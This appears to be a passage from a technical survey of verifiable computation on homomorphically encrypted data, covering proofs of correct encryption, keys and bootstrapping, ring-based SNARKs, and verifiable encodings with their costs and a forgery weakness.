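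A scheme has *circuit privacy* if nobody can distinguish the result of a computation from a fresh encryption of the same answer. Izabachène and Bourse (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Sanitization for TFHE*, require this to hold even against someone who knows the secret key, as a customer usually does. In TFHE, the server can achieve circuit privacy by adding randomness when it bootstraps the result. Earlier methods needed several bootstrappings or randomness throughout the operation. Hwang (2025), in *Practical TFHE Ciphertext Sanitization for Oblivious Circuit Evaluation*, reduced this to a single ordinary bootstrapping with a light random step before and after it. Circuit privacy does not hide the answers, so a customer who collects enough of them may still learn a lot about the model.

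Noise flooding also assumes an honest client. Hwang, Lee and colleagues note in *Practical Zero-Knowledge PIOP for Public Key and Ciphertext Generation* that protecting against a dishonest client requires the client to prove that its keys and ciphertexts are well formed.

### What remains unproved

**The proof does not show that the inputs are well formed.** The server can prove its claim for any ct_in, including pairs such as (192, 0) that nobody encrypted. Only a client who encrypted the data knows where they came from. Others need a *proof of valid encryption* from the data owner. In BFV, the public key is a pair (pk₀, pk₁), and the data owner encrypts m by computing pk₀·u + e₀ + Δ·m and pk₁·u + e₁, where u, e₀ and e₁ are small and random. The data owner proves that it knows values that give this ciphertext, that m is between 0 and t − 1, and that u, e₀ and e₁ are small. For example, to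 show that a coefficient c is −1, 0 or 1, it proves that (c − 1)·c·(c + 1) = 0.

Practical proofs that an input ciphertext is valid do exist. Zama's *Zero-knowledge proofs*, part of the TFHE-rs guide, describes clients that generate the proof as they encrypt and a server that checks it before computing. For BFV, *Proving BFV input-ciphertext validity in Noir/UltraHonk (ZKPoK for fhEVM-style inputs)* reports about 0.9 seconds per proof with 1,024 coefficients. *Practical Zero-Knowledge PIOP for Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, reports results for CKKS with 16,384 coefficients, a more realistic size for long computations. Proving a ciphertext valid took 7.9 seconds and checking the proof took 0.07 seconds, on one core of a MacBook Air.

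**The proof does not show that the keys are well formed.** The relinearisation key should contain encryptions of s². If it contains something else, an honest server will run Eval correctly, produce a valid proof and return a wrong answer. In 2023, Viand and colleagues thought that proving key generation and encryption correct would take too much computation to be practical, which now looks too pessimistic. On the same laptop, Hwang and colleagues proved a relinearisation key and two rotation keys correct in 9.6 seconds, and the server could check the proof in 0.6 seconds. Proving a compressed TFHE bootstrapping key correct took 3.5 seconds. A client needs to do this only once per set of keys, and the software is open source.

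Proving that a computation was done correctly does not by itself show that the noise stayed within bounds. An honest server can prove that it correctly added seventeen copies of (51, 219), even though the noise overflows. Nobody without the secret key can measure the noise in a ciphertext, but a verifier can calculate in advance how large it could get from the circuit, the parameters, the noise allowed in a fresh encryption and the largest inputs in W. Viand and colleagues build this into their construction, which admits only functions whose results decrypt correctly for every permitted x and w. Ensuring that the noise stays within bounds therefore requires careful parameters and a range check inside the proof. Both are available, although guaranteed bounds need larger parameters than the average-case estimates that libraries often use.

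The proof leaves open whether the key holder reports the answer honestly. Everyone else has to take the key holder's word for what ct_out contains, unless it supplies a *proof of correct decryption*. For a BFV ciphertext (a, b), the key holder would show, without revealing s, that it knows the secret s behind the public key and that b − a·s is within Δ/2 of Δ·m. *Verifiable Decryption for BGV* (Silde, 2021) presents such a proof for BGV, with a published implementation. It works best when the key holder proves many decryptions together. Alternatively, several parties can share the key. Ballandras, Bootland and colleagues (2026) presented a system for TFHE, BGV and BFV in which the parties generate the key and decrypt jointly, so no single party has to be trusted with either task.

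The proof does not establish that the inputs are true, because a well-formed ciphertext can contain an invented number. The usual remedy is for the device that records the data to sign them. The data owner then proves that the ciphertext encrypts a value with a valid signature. Signatures are widely used and a SNARK can include a signature check, but the timings above do not cover one, and it adds to the data owner's work. Even then, the signature only identifies the device, so an image of the wrong patient can still carry a scanner's valid signature.

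The proof does not establish that f is the right program, but this is simple to check if the program is public. The parties publish the circuit or a hash of it, and a careful verifier compiles the program independently and compares the result with what was published. The proof must then be checked against that specific circuit. Walter makes the function an explicit input to decryption because a definition could otherwise be satisfied by any function from a permitted family. To hide the program as well as the data, the server would have to run a universal circuit, which takes another circuit as its input. Viand and colleagues consider this infeasible for most applications.

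Hidden weights are easier, because a commitment can fix them while the circuit stays public. *Succinctly Verifiable Computation over Additively-Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2026) proves this kind of claim, in which the server's private inputs match published commitments. Its simpler encryption lets the server add encrypted values and multiply them by its own numbers, but not multiply two encrypted values together. This is enough for a linear model but not for a deep network.

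A commitment shows that the server's data have not changed, but not that they were correct to begin with. Viand and colleagues give the example of a private search service that hides certain Wikipedia articles. If the server removes them before committing to the database, all its later proofs will still be valid.

No proof of computation shows whether f is accurate or safe, because a bad model run correctly gives bad answers with valid proofs. Viand and colleagues suggest that the client test the model on cases with known answers after the server has committed to the weights, then require every later proof to use the same commitment. This stops the server from switching to a cheaper model after the test, but the client still knows only how the model performed on the test cases.

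### A hospital and a diagnosis service

Suppose a hospital encrypts a patient's CT scan with CKKS and sends it to a diagnosis service. The hospital generated the keys and keeps the secret key. The service runs a published network with private weights, and it committed to those weights before a regulator tested the model. It returns an encrypted score and a publicly verifiable proof. The hospital decrypts the score, rounds it to 0.91 for "tumour", tells the patient, and sends a claim to her insurer. The hospital, patient and insurer all have the ciphertexts, the commitment and good reason to trust the proof system's setup, and each finds the proof valid.

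| Conclusion | Hospital | Patient | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service ran the published network on the submitted ciphertexts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It used the weights that the regulator tested | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The ciphertexts contain this patient's scan | Yes, from its own records | Only if the hospital gives her the scan and the randomness used to encrypt it, so that she can repeat the encryption | No. It needs a signed scan and a proof of valid encryption |
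| The keys were sound and the noise stayed within bounds | Yes, if the parameters allow for the worst case | Not without proofs of valid keys and encryption | Not without proofs of valid keys and encryption |
| The network's score was 0.91 | Yes, within the error of CKKS | Not without a proof of correct decryption | Not without a proof of correct decryption |
| The service did not see the scan | Yes, but because of the encryption and not the proof | Only if she trusts the hospital with the key and the scan | Only if it trusts the hospital with the key and the scan |
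| The patient has a tumour | No | No | No |

The proof is most useful to the hospital because the hospital already knows that the conditions for correctness hold. The insurer learns only that a tested model turned some ciphertexts into another ciphertext, which isn't enough to justify paying a claim.

Supplying the missing evidence would take substantial computation. A CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels fills 16 ciphertexts, with one pixel per coefficient and 16,384 coefficients per ciphertext. At the speed Hwang and colleagues measured, the hospital would need about two minutes on one laptop core to prove those encryptions valid, and about ten and a half hours for a scan of 300 slices. It can divide the work among many cores because each ciphertext has its own proof. The signature check and the proof of decryption would take additional time.

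Even with all of these, the insurer could not rule out that the hospital had submitted five scans of the same patient and based its claim on the highest score. The insurer would need a record of every query, and the service cannot tell from the ciphertexts which queries concern the same person.

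## How does a server prove that it handled the ciphertexts correctly?

The diagnosis service in the hospital example has to turn everything it did to the ciphertexts into equations that a SNARK can handle. The earlier equation, w³ + 2w = 33, involved three multiplications, but multiplying two full-sized ciphertexts involves hundreds of thousands. These multiplications also follow different rules of arithmetic from those that most SNARKs use.

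### Two kinds of arithmetic

Most SNARKs calculate modulo a single prime of about 256 bits, because their security depends on the size of that prime. An FHE scheme calculates with polynomials modulo a number Q, which can have more than 1,000 bits. Libraries choose Q as a product of small primes, often of about 30 bits, so that they can split calculations into pieces that fit a processor's 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

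A SNARK can emulate arithmetic modulo a small prime q. To show that a·b leaves remainder r when divided by q, the server supplies a whole number k with a·b = k·q + r and proves that k and r are both smaller than q. For a 30-bit prime, proving these bounds by splitting k and r into bits adds about 60 equations per multiplication. Multiplying two 4,096-coefficient polynomials term by term takes 16.8 million multiplications. The number-theoretic transform (NTT), the fast method that FHE libraries use, reduces this to about 78,000, but the server has to repeat them for every prime in Q.

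Alternatively, the FHE scheme could use the SNARK's prime as its modulus. In *Flexible and Efficient Verifiable Computation on Encrypted Data*, Bois, Cascudo and colleagues calculate how much longer this makes the ciphertexts. A computation that needs a modulus of only 50 bits can use polynomials of 2,048 coefficients. With a 250-bit prime, it needs 16,384 coefficients to be secure, which makes every ciphertext 40 times longer.

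Neither approach makes rounding easy to prove. Modulus switching, rescaling and the digit-splitting in relinearisation are not sums and products modulo Q, so the server has to prove them by other means.

### Checking a product at one point

The random-point test that SNARKs use also works for ciphertext multiplication, because ring-LWE ciphertexts already consist of polynomials.

Take the modulus 17 and polynomials with two coefficients, where X² counts as −1. Ordinary multiplication of 1 + 2X by 3 + X gives 3 + 7X + 2X², and replacing X² with −1 leaves 1 + 7X. The replacement amounts to subtracting 2·(X² + 1), so the server can write

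(1 + 2X)(3 + X) = (1 + 7X) + 2·(X² + 1) (mod 17)

The 2 in front of the last bracket is the quotient. This equation holds for ordinary polynomials, without the rule about X², so a verifier can substitute any number for X. At X = 5, the left side is 11·8 and the right side is 36 + 2·26. Both are 88, which is 3 modulo 17. Without the quotient term, the right side would be 36, which is 2 modulo 17, and the two sides would not match. The verifier would still compare just two numbers if the polynomials had 4,096 coefficients each.

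A dishonest server might claim that the product is 0 and the quotient is 0. The left side is zero at X = 8 and X = 14, so this lie passes at 2 of the 17 possible points. For polynomials with N coefficients, both sides have degree at most 2N − 2, so a false claim can hold at no more than 2N − 2 points. If the server cannot predict the point, a lie therefore passes with a probability of at most

(2N − 2)/q

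With N = 2¹⁵ and a 60-bit prime, this error probability is about 2¹⁶/2⁶⁰, or 2⁻⁴⁴. That would be small enough if a verifier picked the point and the server had one try. In a non-interactive proof, the point comes from a hash, so the server can privately change a detail and hash again until it gets a point at which a false proof passes. A well-equipped attacker can make 2⁴⁴ attempts, so designers usually aim for an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or less.

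One remedy is to check the identity at three independent points. A false claim passes all three checks with a probability of about 2⁻¹³². The other is to draw the point from a larger field that contains the numbers modulo q. In the toy example, one can add a new element Y with Y² = 3, an equation that no number modulo 17 satisfies. The elements a + bY form an *extension field* with 17² = 289 members. At X = Y, for example, both sides of the identity are 9 + 7Y. The larger field lowers the error bound from 2/17 to 2/289. For the 60-bit prime, a field of q² elements lowers the bound to about 2⁻¹⁰⁴.

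### Proofs of additions and multiplications

Fiore, Gennaro and Pastro used the random-point idea in their 2014 paper, but they had to hide the point k from the server, so they published its powers as exponents of a group element, from which nobody can feasibly recover k. The server could then combine these into a hidden value of any polynomial at k. It could add hidden values easily, but multiplying two of them required a pairing, an operation on elliptic curves that works only once, so the scheme was limited to functions of degree 2. The scheme also could not handle the reduction modulo Xᴺ + 1, and checking a result required the same secret key that the client had used to encode its inputs.

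In 2020, Fiore, Nitulescu and Pointcheval, in *Boosting Verifiable Computation on Encrypted Data*, removed these three restrictions by choosing the point late instead of hiding it. The verifier starts with a commitment to the input ciphertexts. The server then does the following:

1. It evaluates the function f on the ciphertexts, which gives an output polynomial P and a quotient T, and commits to T.
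2. It hashes both commitments together with P to get the point k.
3. It evaluates every input polynomial and T at k, commits to the resulting numbers, and proves with one SNARK that they are the values of the committed polynomials.
4. It proves with another SNARK that applying f to those numbers and subtracting T(k)·(kᴺ + 1) gives P(k).

The SNARK in the last step handles a circuit about as large as the original function on plain numbers. The length of the polynomials affects only the steps that read them. For a quadratic function of 100 inputs with 10,000 terms, on polynomials with 8,000 coefficients, a proof that followed every coefficient through the whole function would take work proportional to 80 million. By the formula that Fiore, Nitulescu and Pointcheval give, their method takes work proportional to about 810,000.

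Their method also lets a server that uses noise flooding prove that it added an encryption of 0. The setup includes a public list of honestly generated encryptions of 0, roughly as many as the security level in bits. The server adds a random selection from the list to its output and proves that it multiplied each entry by either 0 or 1, without having to prove anything about the noise itself.

The scheme still fixes the degree of the function in advance, requires the FHE modulus to be the SNARK's large prime, and excludes modulus switching and rounding. In 2021, Bois and colleagues removed the restriction on the modulus. The difficulty is that a polynomial can have more zeros than its degree when the modulus is composite. Modulo 15, for example, 3X has degree 1 but is zero at 0, 5 and 10. The error bound still holds if the random point comes from an *exceptional set*, in which the difference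 of any two distinct members has an inverse. Modulo 15, the largest exceptional sets have three members, such as {0, 1, 2}. Modulo a power of 2, they have only two, which is too few for a useful random test.

The solution is again to enlarge the number system, much as adding Y did in the toy. Bois and colleagues map each ciphertext polynomial into a *Galois ring*, the counterpart of an extension field for a modulus that is a power of a prime. If the modulus is a power of 2, a polynomial with 2,048 coefficients compresses to an element with about 128, and if it is a large prime, a single number is enough. The server then proves the computation on the compressed elements. The FHE scheme can use whatever modulus suits it, and anyone can check the proof.

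Rinocchio, a SNARK by Ganesh, Nitulescu and Soria-Vazquez, works directly on ring elements, so one multiplication of polynomials is one equation. It doesn't have to imitate arithmetic modulo small primes, but only a designated verifier can check its proofs. Like the scheme of Bois and colleagues, it does not support the maintenance operations.

*Verifiable FHE via Lattice-based SNARKs* (Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues, 2024) explains why this limits both systems to very shallow circuits. Without relinearisation, the number of polynomials in a ciphertext roughly doubles with each level of multiplication. In the scheme of Bois and colleagues, the degrees double as well, because the server puts off the reduction modulo Xᴺ + 1, so after five levels a ciphertext is about a thousand times its original size. Noise also grows far faster without modulus switching, so the modulus would have to be enormous.

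### Proofs of the maintenance operations

Rinocchio adapts the SNARK to rings. Atapoor and colleagues instead split the ring into small prime fields and used a SNARK that works in those fields.

FHE libraries already split their data this way for speed. They store a number modulo Q as its remainders modulo the primes in Q, and they store a polynomial as its values at the points where Xᴺ + 1 is zero. In the toy example, X² + 1 is zero at X = 4 and X = 13 modulo 17. The polynomial 1 + 2X has the values 9 and 10 at these points, and 3 + X has the values 7 and 16. Multiplying the two values at each point gives 12 and 7, which are the values of 1 + 7X. The calculation needs no quotient, because any multiple of X² + 1 is zero at these points. A ciphertext multiplication becomes a long list of small, independent multiplications, and the server could give a separate proof for each prime.

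Maintenance operations make the primes depend on each other. For example, the number 8 modulo 15 is represented by its remainders 2 (modulo 3) and 3 (modulo 5). If the next step needs that number modulo 7, the server has to use both remainders. It therefore has to convert back from the NTT form and pass values between the calculations for different primes. Atapoor and colleagues split the computation into layers at these points, with one proof for each prime in each layer. The outputs of one layer, which are ciphertexts or pieces of them, become public inputs to the next, so the server has to send them to the verifier along with the proofs.

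The SNARK they used, by Ishai and others, rests on a lattice assumption, so it does not need a large prime for its security. But it must be run several times to make the soundness error small enough. With about a million equations and a 30-bit prime, one run has an error of about 2⁻⁹, so they used 15 runs. With 60-bit primes, four would have been enough.

They tested the method on BGV with polynomials of 4,096 coefficients and a modulus made of three 30-bit primes. The computation was a small neural network with up to 100 encrypted inputs, three hidden neurons and one output neuron, each of which squares its result. The six proofs covered about 3.1 million equations, and converting to and from the NTT form accounted for the largest share of them. For 100 inputs, proving took 167 seconds and checking took 0.9 seconds. By their account, the only earlier implementation had needed 443 seconds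 to prove a single ciphertext multiplication, without maintenance. The setup ran for about 40 minutes and produced 11.6 GB of public data for the prover, though they think reusing one circuit for several layers could make the data about six times smaller.

The 167 seconds were for a very small network. It multiplies two ciphertexts only four times, once per neuron, and the rest is additions and multiplications by plain weights. Each ciphertext can hold 4,096 numbers, so the computation is equivalent to about 1.3 million multiplications on plain data. A laptop can do those in about a millisecond, much less time than the client spent checking the proof. Atapoor and colleagues calculate that outsourcing begins to save the client work, in principle, when the width of each layer exceeds roughly the square of the number of layers. They also left out zero knowledge, so the test did not protect the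 server's weights. The verifier also needs a secret key. The experiment showed that a server can prove relinearisation and modulus switching, but not yet that the proof would be worthwhile for a client.

Lattice-based SNARKs were also meant to withstand quantum computers. *Quantum Oblivious LWE Sampling and Insecurity of Standard Model Lattice-Based SNARKs* (2024) showed that the assumptions behind several of them, including the one by Ishai and others, fail against quantum attackers. This removes the argument for their quantum security, but does not by itself provide a way to forge a proof.

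*Verifiable Computation for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, August 2025) presents proofs for CKKS that anyone can check and that include key switching and rescaling. The server supplies the rounded value as an extra input and proves only that it is correct, which avoids repeating the rounding inside the proof.

For example, suppose the server has to divide 219 by 4 and drop the remainder, and the proof calculates modulo 256. The server supplies the quotient 54 and the remainder 3, and the proof checks that 4·54 + 3 = 219. It must also check that the quotient is below 64 and the remainder is below 4. Without a limit on the remainder, the server could supply 10 and 179. Without a limit on the quotient, it could supply 118 and 3, since 4·118 + 3 = 475, which is also 219 modulo 256. With both limits, only the correct pair passes.

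Key switching works similarly. The server supplies a whole number reconstructed from its remainders, and the proof checks the number's size and remainders. Without the size check, the server could supply 23 instead of 8 for the remainders 2 and 3 above. Both numbers leave the right remainders modulo 3 and 5, but they differ modulo 7, so the server could change the result of the next step.

Most of the difficulty therefore lies in the *range checks*, the proofs that a number stays below a limit. A common method is a lookup argument, which proves that a value occurs in a public table. A table of all permitted polynomials with 32,768 coefficients of 300 bits each would have 2 to the power of 9.8 million rows. Cascudo and colleagues break the polynomials into pieces small enough for a table of practical size.

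They also adapted CKKS to the proof system. Usually, Xᴺ + 1 splits completely modulo each prime, which makes the NTT fast but limits the exceptional set to the size of the smallest prime. They chose 49-bit primes for which it splits only into factors of degree 4. The exceptional set then has about 2¹⁹⁶ members, so a single random point is enough, but the transform is slower. With 16,384 coefficients and six primes, a CKKS multiplication took 8.5 milliseconds, compared with 7.2 for ordinary CKKS built on HEXL, Intel's fast arithmetic library. They also changed rescaling, which normally drops a prime and so moves the ciphertext to a smaller ring. Their version sets the dropped part to zero and keeps the same ring, so one proof system can cover the whole computation.

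For the sums and products, they use a variant of GKR, a protocol that checks a circuit layer by layer. The server supplies the result of every maintenance step as an input, which splits a deep computation into shallow pieces that the protocol can check in parallel. The combined circuit always has depth 4, however deep the original was. Their comparison of systems marks bootstrapping with a question mark, and *Northstar* (2026) describes the method as limited to levelled CKKS. The hospital's diagnosis network would therefore have to fit a depth chosen in advance.

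### Proofs of bootstrapping

TFHE bootstrapping shifts a lookup table in a loop of 600 to 700 rounds. Zama's *Verifiable FHE Bootstrapping using SNARKs* reports that writing out the whole loop as one circuit used up the 128 GB of memory on a cloud machine, even with moderate toy parameters.

Tremblay Thibault and Walter then proved the loop one round at a time, a method known as *incrementally verifiable computation*. In each round, the server makes one proof that it carried out the round correctly and checked the previous round's proof. The last proof therefore covers every round, and the server never needs memory for more than one. The method requires a SNARK that can efficiently check its own proofs inside a new proof, so they chose plonky2. They also adapted TFHE to plonky2 by using its 64-bit prime as the ciphertext modulus and rewriting key switching to use the same kind of multiplication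 as the loop. The parameters still target 128 bits of security.

The prover's memory requirement dropped enough for it to run on an ordinary laptop. *Proving Correct Execution of TFHE's Bootstrapping using plonky2* (Tremblay Thibault, 2025) reports that proving took just under 20 minutes on an Hpc7a machine in Amazon's cloud. The proof was about 200 kB and took less than 10 milliseconds to check. Risc0 and SP1, general-purpose systems that prove the execution of ordinary programs, were at least 100 times slower.

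Those 20 minutes are for proving one bootstrapping, which takes milliseconds without a proof. A small circuit with 100 bootstrappings would take about 33 hours on the same machine, although several machines could share the work. Zama lists extending the proof from one bootstrapping to a full circuit as an open question. Using plonky2's own prime avoided the extra work of emulating a different modulus, but plonky2 still handles a polynomial as separate numbers. Huang and colleagues attribute the slowness to this, and *Northstar* similarly attributes it to the NTTs inside the circuit.

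Huang and colleagues' own scheme for FHEW treats polynomials as its basic objects, as Rinocchio does, but includes the steps that Rinocchio excludes. They chose FHEW because its bootstrapping stays almost entirely within one ring. The exceptions are digit-splitting, modulus switching, and two steps in rotating the lookup table: computing a power of X from a given exponent, and extracting a coefficient. They express these as ring equations too. For digit-splitting, they use the usual test that each bit x satisfies x·x = x. Once an exponent is split into bits, they compute the required power of X as a product of known powers.

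In some rings, the equation x·x = x has solutions other than 0 and 1. Modulo 17, with X² = −1, for example, 9 + 2X equals its own square, so a server could pass it off as a bit. Huang and colleagues state that only 0 and 1 satisfy the equation in their ring, but anyone who adapted the method to another modulus would have to establish this again.

The paper gives the scheme's proof size and running times as growth rates. Proof size and checking time grow only with powers of the logarithm of the circuit's size, but proving time grows with the square of the circuit's size, so a circuit with ten times as many gates takes about 100 times as long to prove. According to the paper, a known technique that exploits the many zeros in the equations could make this growth linear. The proof also assumes a public circuit with no private inputs from the server, so it would not cover hidden weights.

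HasteBoots (2025) cut the time to prove a bootstrapping to seconds by replacing the general-purpose circuit with protocols designed for FHE operations. At five seconds each, 100 bootstrappings would take about eight minutes to prove instead of 33 hours. *Northstar* (November 2026) reviews a proof of TFHE bootstrapping that appears to be HasteBoots and finds it efficient by only some measures, depending on how the server commits to its polynomials. A commitment method that is fast for the prover often makes proofs longer or slower to check. *Northstar* also argues that such protocols do not fit proof systems built on polynomials in one variable, and proposes its own way of proving ring arithmetic in those systems.

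Another line of work uses *folding* instead of having each proof check the one before. The server merges two claims into a single claim of the same size by taking a random combination of them, repeats this until one claim is left, and proves only that one. *Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding* (Deo and Tremblay Thibault, 2026) built the first such system from lattices and applied it to TFHE. Its proofs were smaller than the best earlier ones, but proving and checking both took much longer, even though working with rings directly might be expected to make it faster than plonky2. The paper identifies hash functions as a remaining obstacle, because the server has to account for a hash in every round and nobody has yet designed a hash over rings that takes few equations to prove.

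Deo and Tremblay Thibault also examine a gap in the theory. Showing that a chain of proofs is sound requires extracting each round's hidden inputs from the next round's proof. In the standard argument, the work for this multiplies from round to round, so the argument covers only a small, fixed number of rounds, while a bootstrapping has hundreds. They give an argument that covers longer chains in their construction, under the usual idealisation that the hash function behaves like a random function.

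### Proving less

Many useful computations consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which need neither bootstrapping nor relinearisation if only the vector is encrypted. *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* (Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang, 2026) presents a proof for this case alone. The proof uses the identity from the toy example, with the server supplying the quotients. Evaluating each polynomial at a random point from an extension field reduces it to a single element of that field, and a standard proof system then proves the resulting equation.

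| Work | What the server proves | Parameters | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atapoor and colleagues | A BGV network with 100 encrypted inputs and four neurons | 4,096 coefficients, three 30-bit primes | 167 s | 0.9 s | 187 kB |
| Tremblay Thibault | One TFHE bootstrapping | 64-bit prime, 128-bit security | Under 20 min | Under 10 ms | About 200 kB |
| Tremblay Thibault and colleagues | An encrypted vector times a public matrix | 1,024 coefficients, 64-bit prime, about 100-bit security | Under 1 s to 102 s, depending on the matrix | Faster than the multiplication itself for large matrices | 183–250 kB |

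Unlike the small BGV network, the matrix proof can save the client time. For a large enough matrix, the client spends less time encrypting, checking and decrypting than it would spend multiplying the matrix by the vector. According to Tremblay Thibault and colleagues, no earlier verifiable scheme had achieved this at scale. At the smallest matrix size where outsourcing saves the client time, the server needs only seconds to make the proof. More than half of the proving time goes into commitments to polynomials, so a faster commitment method would shorten it.

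The diagnosis service could use such proofs for the linear layers of its network if it were willing to publish its weights, since the method assumes a public matrix. The proofs would not cover the non-linear steps between the layers. The hospital could decrypt after each layer, apply the non-linear step itself and encrypt the result again, but it would then have to exchange messages with the service for every layer. Otherwise the service would have to do those steps under encryption and prove them by one of the slower methods.

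Tremblay Thibault and colleagues also compare their approach with the reverse arrangement, in which the server computes the proof under encryption. This performs better but protects the data no better than plain FHE, so a server that deviates from the protocol could still carry out the key-recovery attacks.

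## Can the check be hidden inside the encrypted data instead?

Relinearisation, modulus switching and NTTs account for most of the work in proving a computation on ciphertexts, but none of them changes the encrypted message. A client that holds the decryption key can check decrypted values instead of a proof that covers these operations. It can mix secret test data with its real data before encrypting, so that the server processes both. Or it can have the server generate an ordinary proof about the plain data under encryption.

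### Messages as lines

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that the holder of a secret key attaches to a message to detect later changes. A *homomorphic authenticator* is a MAC that lets the server combine the tags of the inputs into a valid tag for the result of the agreed function, but not make a valid tag for any other result. Fiore and colleagues attached such tags to ciphertexts. *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics* (Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues, 2022) instead builds them into the messages before encryption. The paper's library, VERITAS, adapts two authenticators from 2013, one by Catalano and Fiore and one by Gennaro and Wichs.

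In Catalano and Fiore's design, the data owner picks one secret number α, and a fresh secret number r for every message m. It replaces m with the line that has the value m at X = 0 and r at X = α:

y(X) = m + ((r − m)/α)·X (mod p)

Here p is a large prime that is also the message modulus. The data owner encrypts the two coefficients separately. It does not have to store r, because r can be recomputed from a secret key and a label such as "payment 17". The labels also stop the server from substituting one payment for another.

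Take p = 17 and α = 3. The message 5 with r = 11 becomes 5 + 2X, and the message 4 with r = 13 becomes 4 + 3X. To multiply the messages, the server multiplies the lines under encryption:

(5 + 2X)(4 + 3X) = 3 + 6X + 6X² (mod 17)

The constant term, 3, is the answer, since 5·4 = 20, which is 3 modulo 17. The client decrypts all three coefficients and evaluates the polynomial at X = 3, which gives 7. An honest result must match 11·13 = 143 there, which is also 7 modulo 17. The same check works for any function f made of additions and multiplications. The client computes f on the r values and compares the result with the decrypted polynomial's value at α.

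Suppose the server adds (X − 1)(X − 2) to the product. The answer rises by 2, and the check still passes if α is 1 or 2. In general, as in the random-point tests of SNARKs, a false polynomial of degree d agrees with the honest one at no more than d points. Since α can be any of p − 1 numbers, the false answer passes the check with probability at most d/(p − 1), or about d/p. Nothing the server receives narrows down α. Even if the server could read the line 5 + 2X, every possible α would fit that line with some value of r.

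With a 56-bit prime and one multiplication, d/p is about 2⁻⁵⁵. That would be too weak for a non-interactive SNARK, but here the server cannot test a forgery without sending it to the client.

Depth affects efficiency more than security. Each multiplication adds the degrees of its factors, so a circuit with D multiplications in a row can reach degree 2ᴰ, and the server may have to return up to 2ᴰ + 1 ciphertexts instead of one. That is 129 ciphertexts at depth 7 and more than a million at depth 20. Chatel and colleagues offer two remedies. One uses a random combination to compress the final result to two ciphertexts, but it gives the server more work. The other, *re-quadratisation*, keeps the degree low throughout but needs the client's help. In the toy example, the client knows that 6X² and X both equal 3 at X = 3, so it could replace 6X² with X and continue with the line 3 + 7X.

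The client must mask such a replacement with random numbers, even though the replacement is encrypted. An unmasked replacement would give the server an encryption of a multiple of α. The server could use that to build a polynomial that is zero at α, add it to the result and change the answer without reading α.

### Copies mixed with challenges

The other encoding in VERITAS follows Gennaro and Wichs. The data owner gives each value λ slots in a ciphertext, puts copies of the value in a random half of them, and fills the rest with random challenges. With four slots, p = 17, the message 1 and the challenges 6 and 9, the vector might be (1, 6, 1, 9). If the function is f(x) = x² + 3, an honest server returns (4, 5, 4, 16). The client has computed f(6) = 5 and f(9) = 16 itself. It accepts the answer 4 because both challenge results match its own and the results for the two copies agree.

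To get a wrong answer accepted, the server has to change every copy in the same way and leave every challenge unchanged. If it can only guess which slots are which, its chance of success here is one in six, because there are six ways to choose two slots from four. For λ = 64, the setting in the main tests, there are about 1.8·10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 slots from 64, so the chance is about 2⁻⁶⁰·⁷. The paper's proof gives 2⁻⁶⁴, which would hold if the data owner tossed a coin for each slot instead of filling exactly half with challenges.

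The server is more likely to cheat successfully if the function has few possible results. Chatel and colleagues allow functions whose result the server can guess with probability up to one third. A server could then write its guess into 48 of the 64 slots and leave 16 alone. It succeeds if the 16 untouched slots are all challenges and the guess is right for the other 16 challenges. The chance of that is still small, about 2⁻⁴⁵.

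These figures assume that a server that cannot see the slots cannot treat them differently. *Verifiable encodings in multigroup fully homomorphic encryption* (2023) relies on the same assumption when it applies the encoding to computations among groups of parties. But the server can compute on what it cannot see. Suppose it knows that the message is a bit. Modulo 17, every number except 0 gives 1 when raised to the 16th power. The expression

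1 − (x·(x − 1))¹⁶

is therefore 1 if x is 0 or 1, and 0 otherwise. The server evaluates it on the encrypted vector (1, 6, 1, 9) and gets an encryption of (1, 0, 1, 0), which marks exactly the copies. It multiplies this by 5 and adds it to the honest result. The client decrypts (9, 5, 9, 16), finds the challenges right and the copies equal, and accepts 9 instead of 4.

With the prime 65,537, computing the power takes 16 squarings, and the trick fails only if one of the challenges is 0 or 1, which happens about one time in a thousand with 32 challenges. It also works for other messages from a small known set, such as pixel values. With a 56-bit prime, the power takes 55 successive squarings, more than a levelled scheme set up for a shallow circuit allows, but a server with a bootstrapping key could still compute it. The paper's security proof fails to rule this out because it replaces the client's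 check with a stricter one that also compares ciphertexts, and assumes that any forgery that passes the client's check also passes the stricter one. The doctored result passes only the client's check. A client could apply the stricter check, but it would have to keep the challenges in separate ciphertexts and repeat the homomorphic computation on them.

The line encoding does not have this weakness. The numbers being encrypted are independent of α, so nothing the server computes from them can depend on α.

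### What the encodings cost

Chatel and colleagues tested both encodings with BFV on five workloads. They used 64 slots for replication and primes of 55 to 58 bits for the lines.

| Workload | Work | BFV alone | Replication | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a rider with 32 drivers | Encoding and encrypting | 2.3 s | 3.6 s | 6.7 s |
| | Server | 0.5 s | About the same | 1.8 s |
| Disease risk from 32,768 genetic variants | Encoding and encrypting | 0.13 s | 9.2 s | 0.4 s |
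| | Server | 1.9 s | 22 s | 6 s |
| Searching 512 domain names | Server | 30 s | 1,500 s | 2,500 s, or 120 s with re-quadratisation |
| Recognising a handwritten digit | Server | 13 s | About the same | Three to four times as long |
| Averaging models from 10 clients | Encoding and encrypting | 4.3 s | 255 s | 11 s |
| | Server | 0.2 s | 13 s | 0.4 s |

Replication adds almost no work for the server if the data leave most slots of a ciphertext empty, because the copies and challenges fit in those slots. If the data already fill the ciphertexts, the client needs up to 64 times as many. For the disease-risk test, replication increased the upload from 6.3 MB to 404 MB, while lines increased it to 13 MB. Lines suit large inputs and shallow functions. For the domain search, which has depth 7, the client needed 21 seconds to decrypt and check all the coefficients. Re-quadratisation cut the client's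 time to 5.5 seconds, most of which it spent helping the server during the computation.

The paper's headline figure of less than three times the baseline is fair for the disease-risk test with lines, but not for the search. Some of the lowest overheads in the table are for replication, the flawed encoding.

For shallow functions, the encodings compare well with proofs about ciphertexts. Chatel and colleagues also ran the model-averaging test with Rinocchio, the SNARK for rings. After about an hour of setup, it took 23 seconds to create a proof and 8 seconds to check it. With lines, the server finished in 0.4 seconds and the client checked the result in 0.7 seconds.

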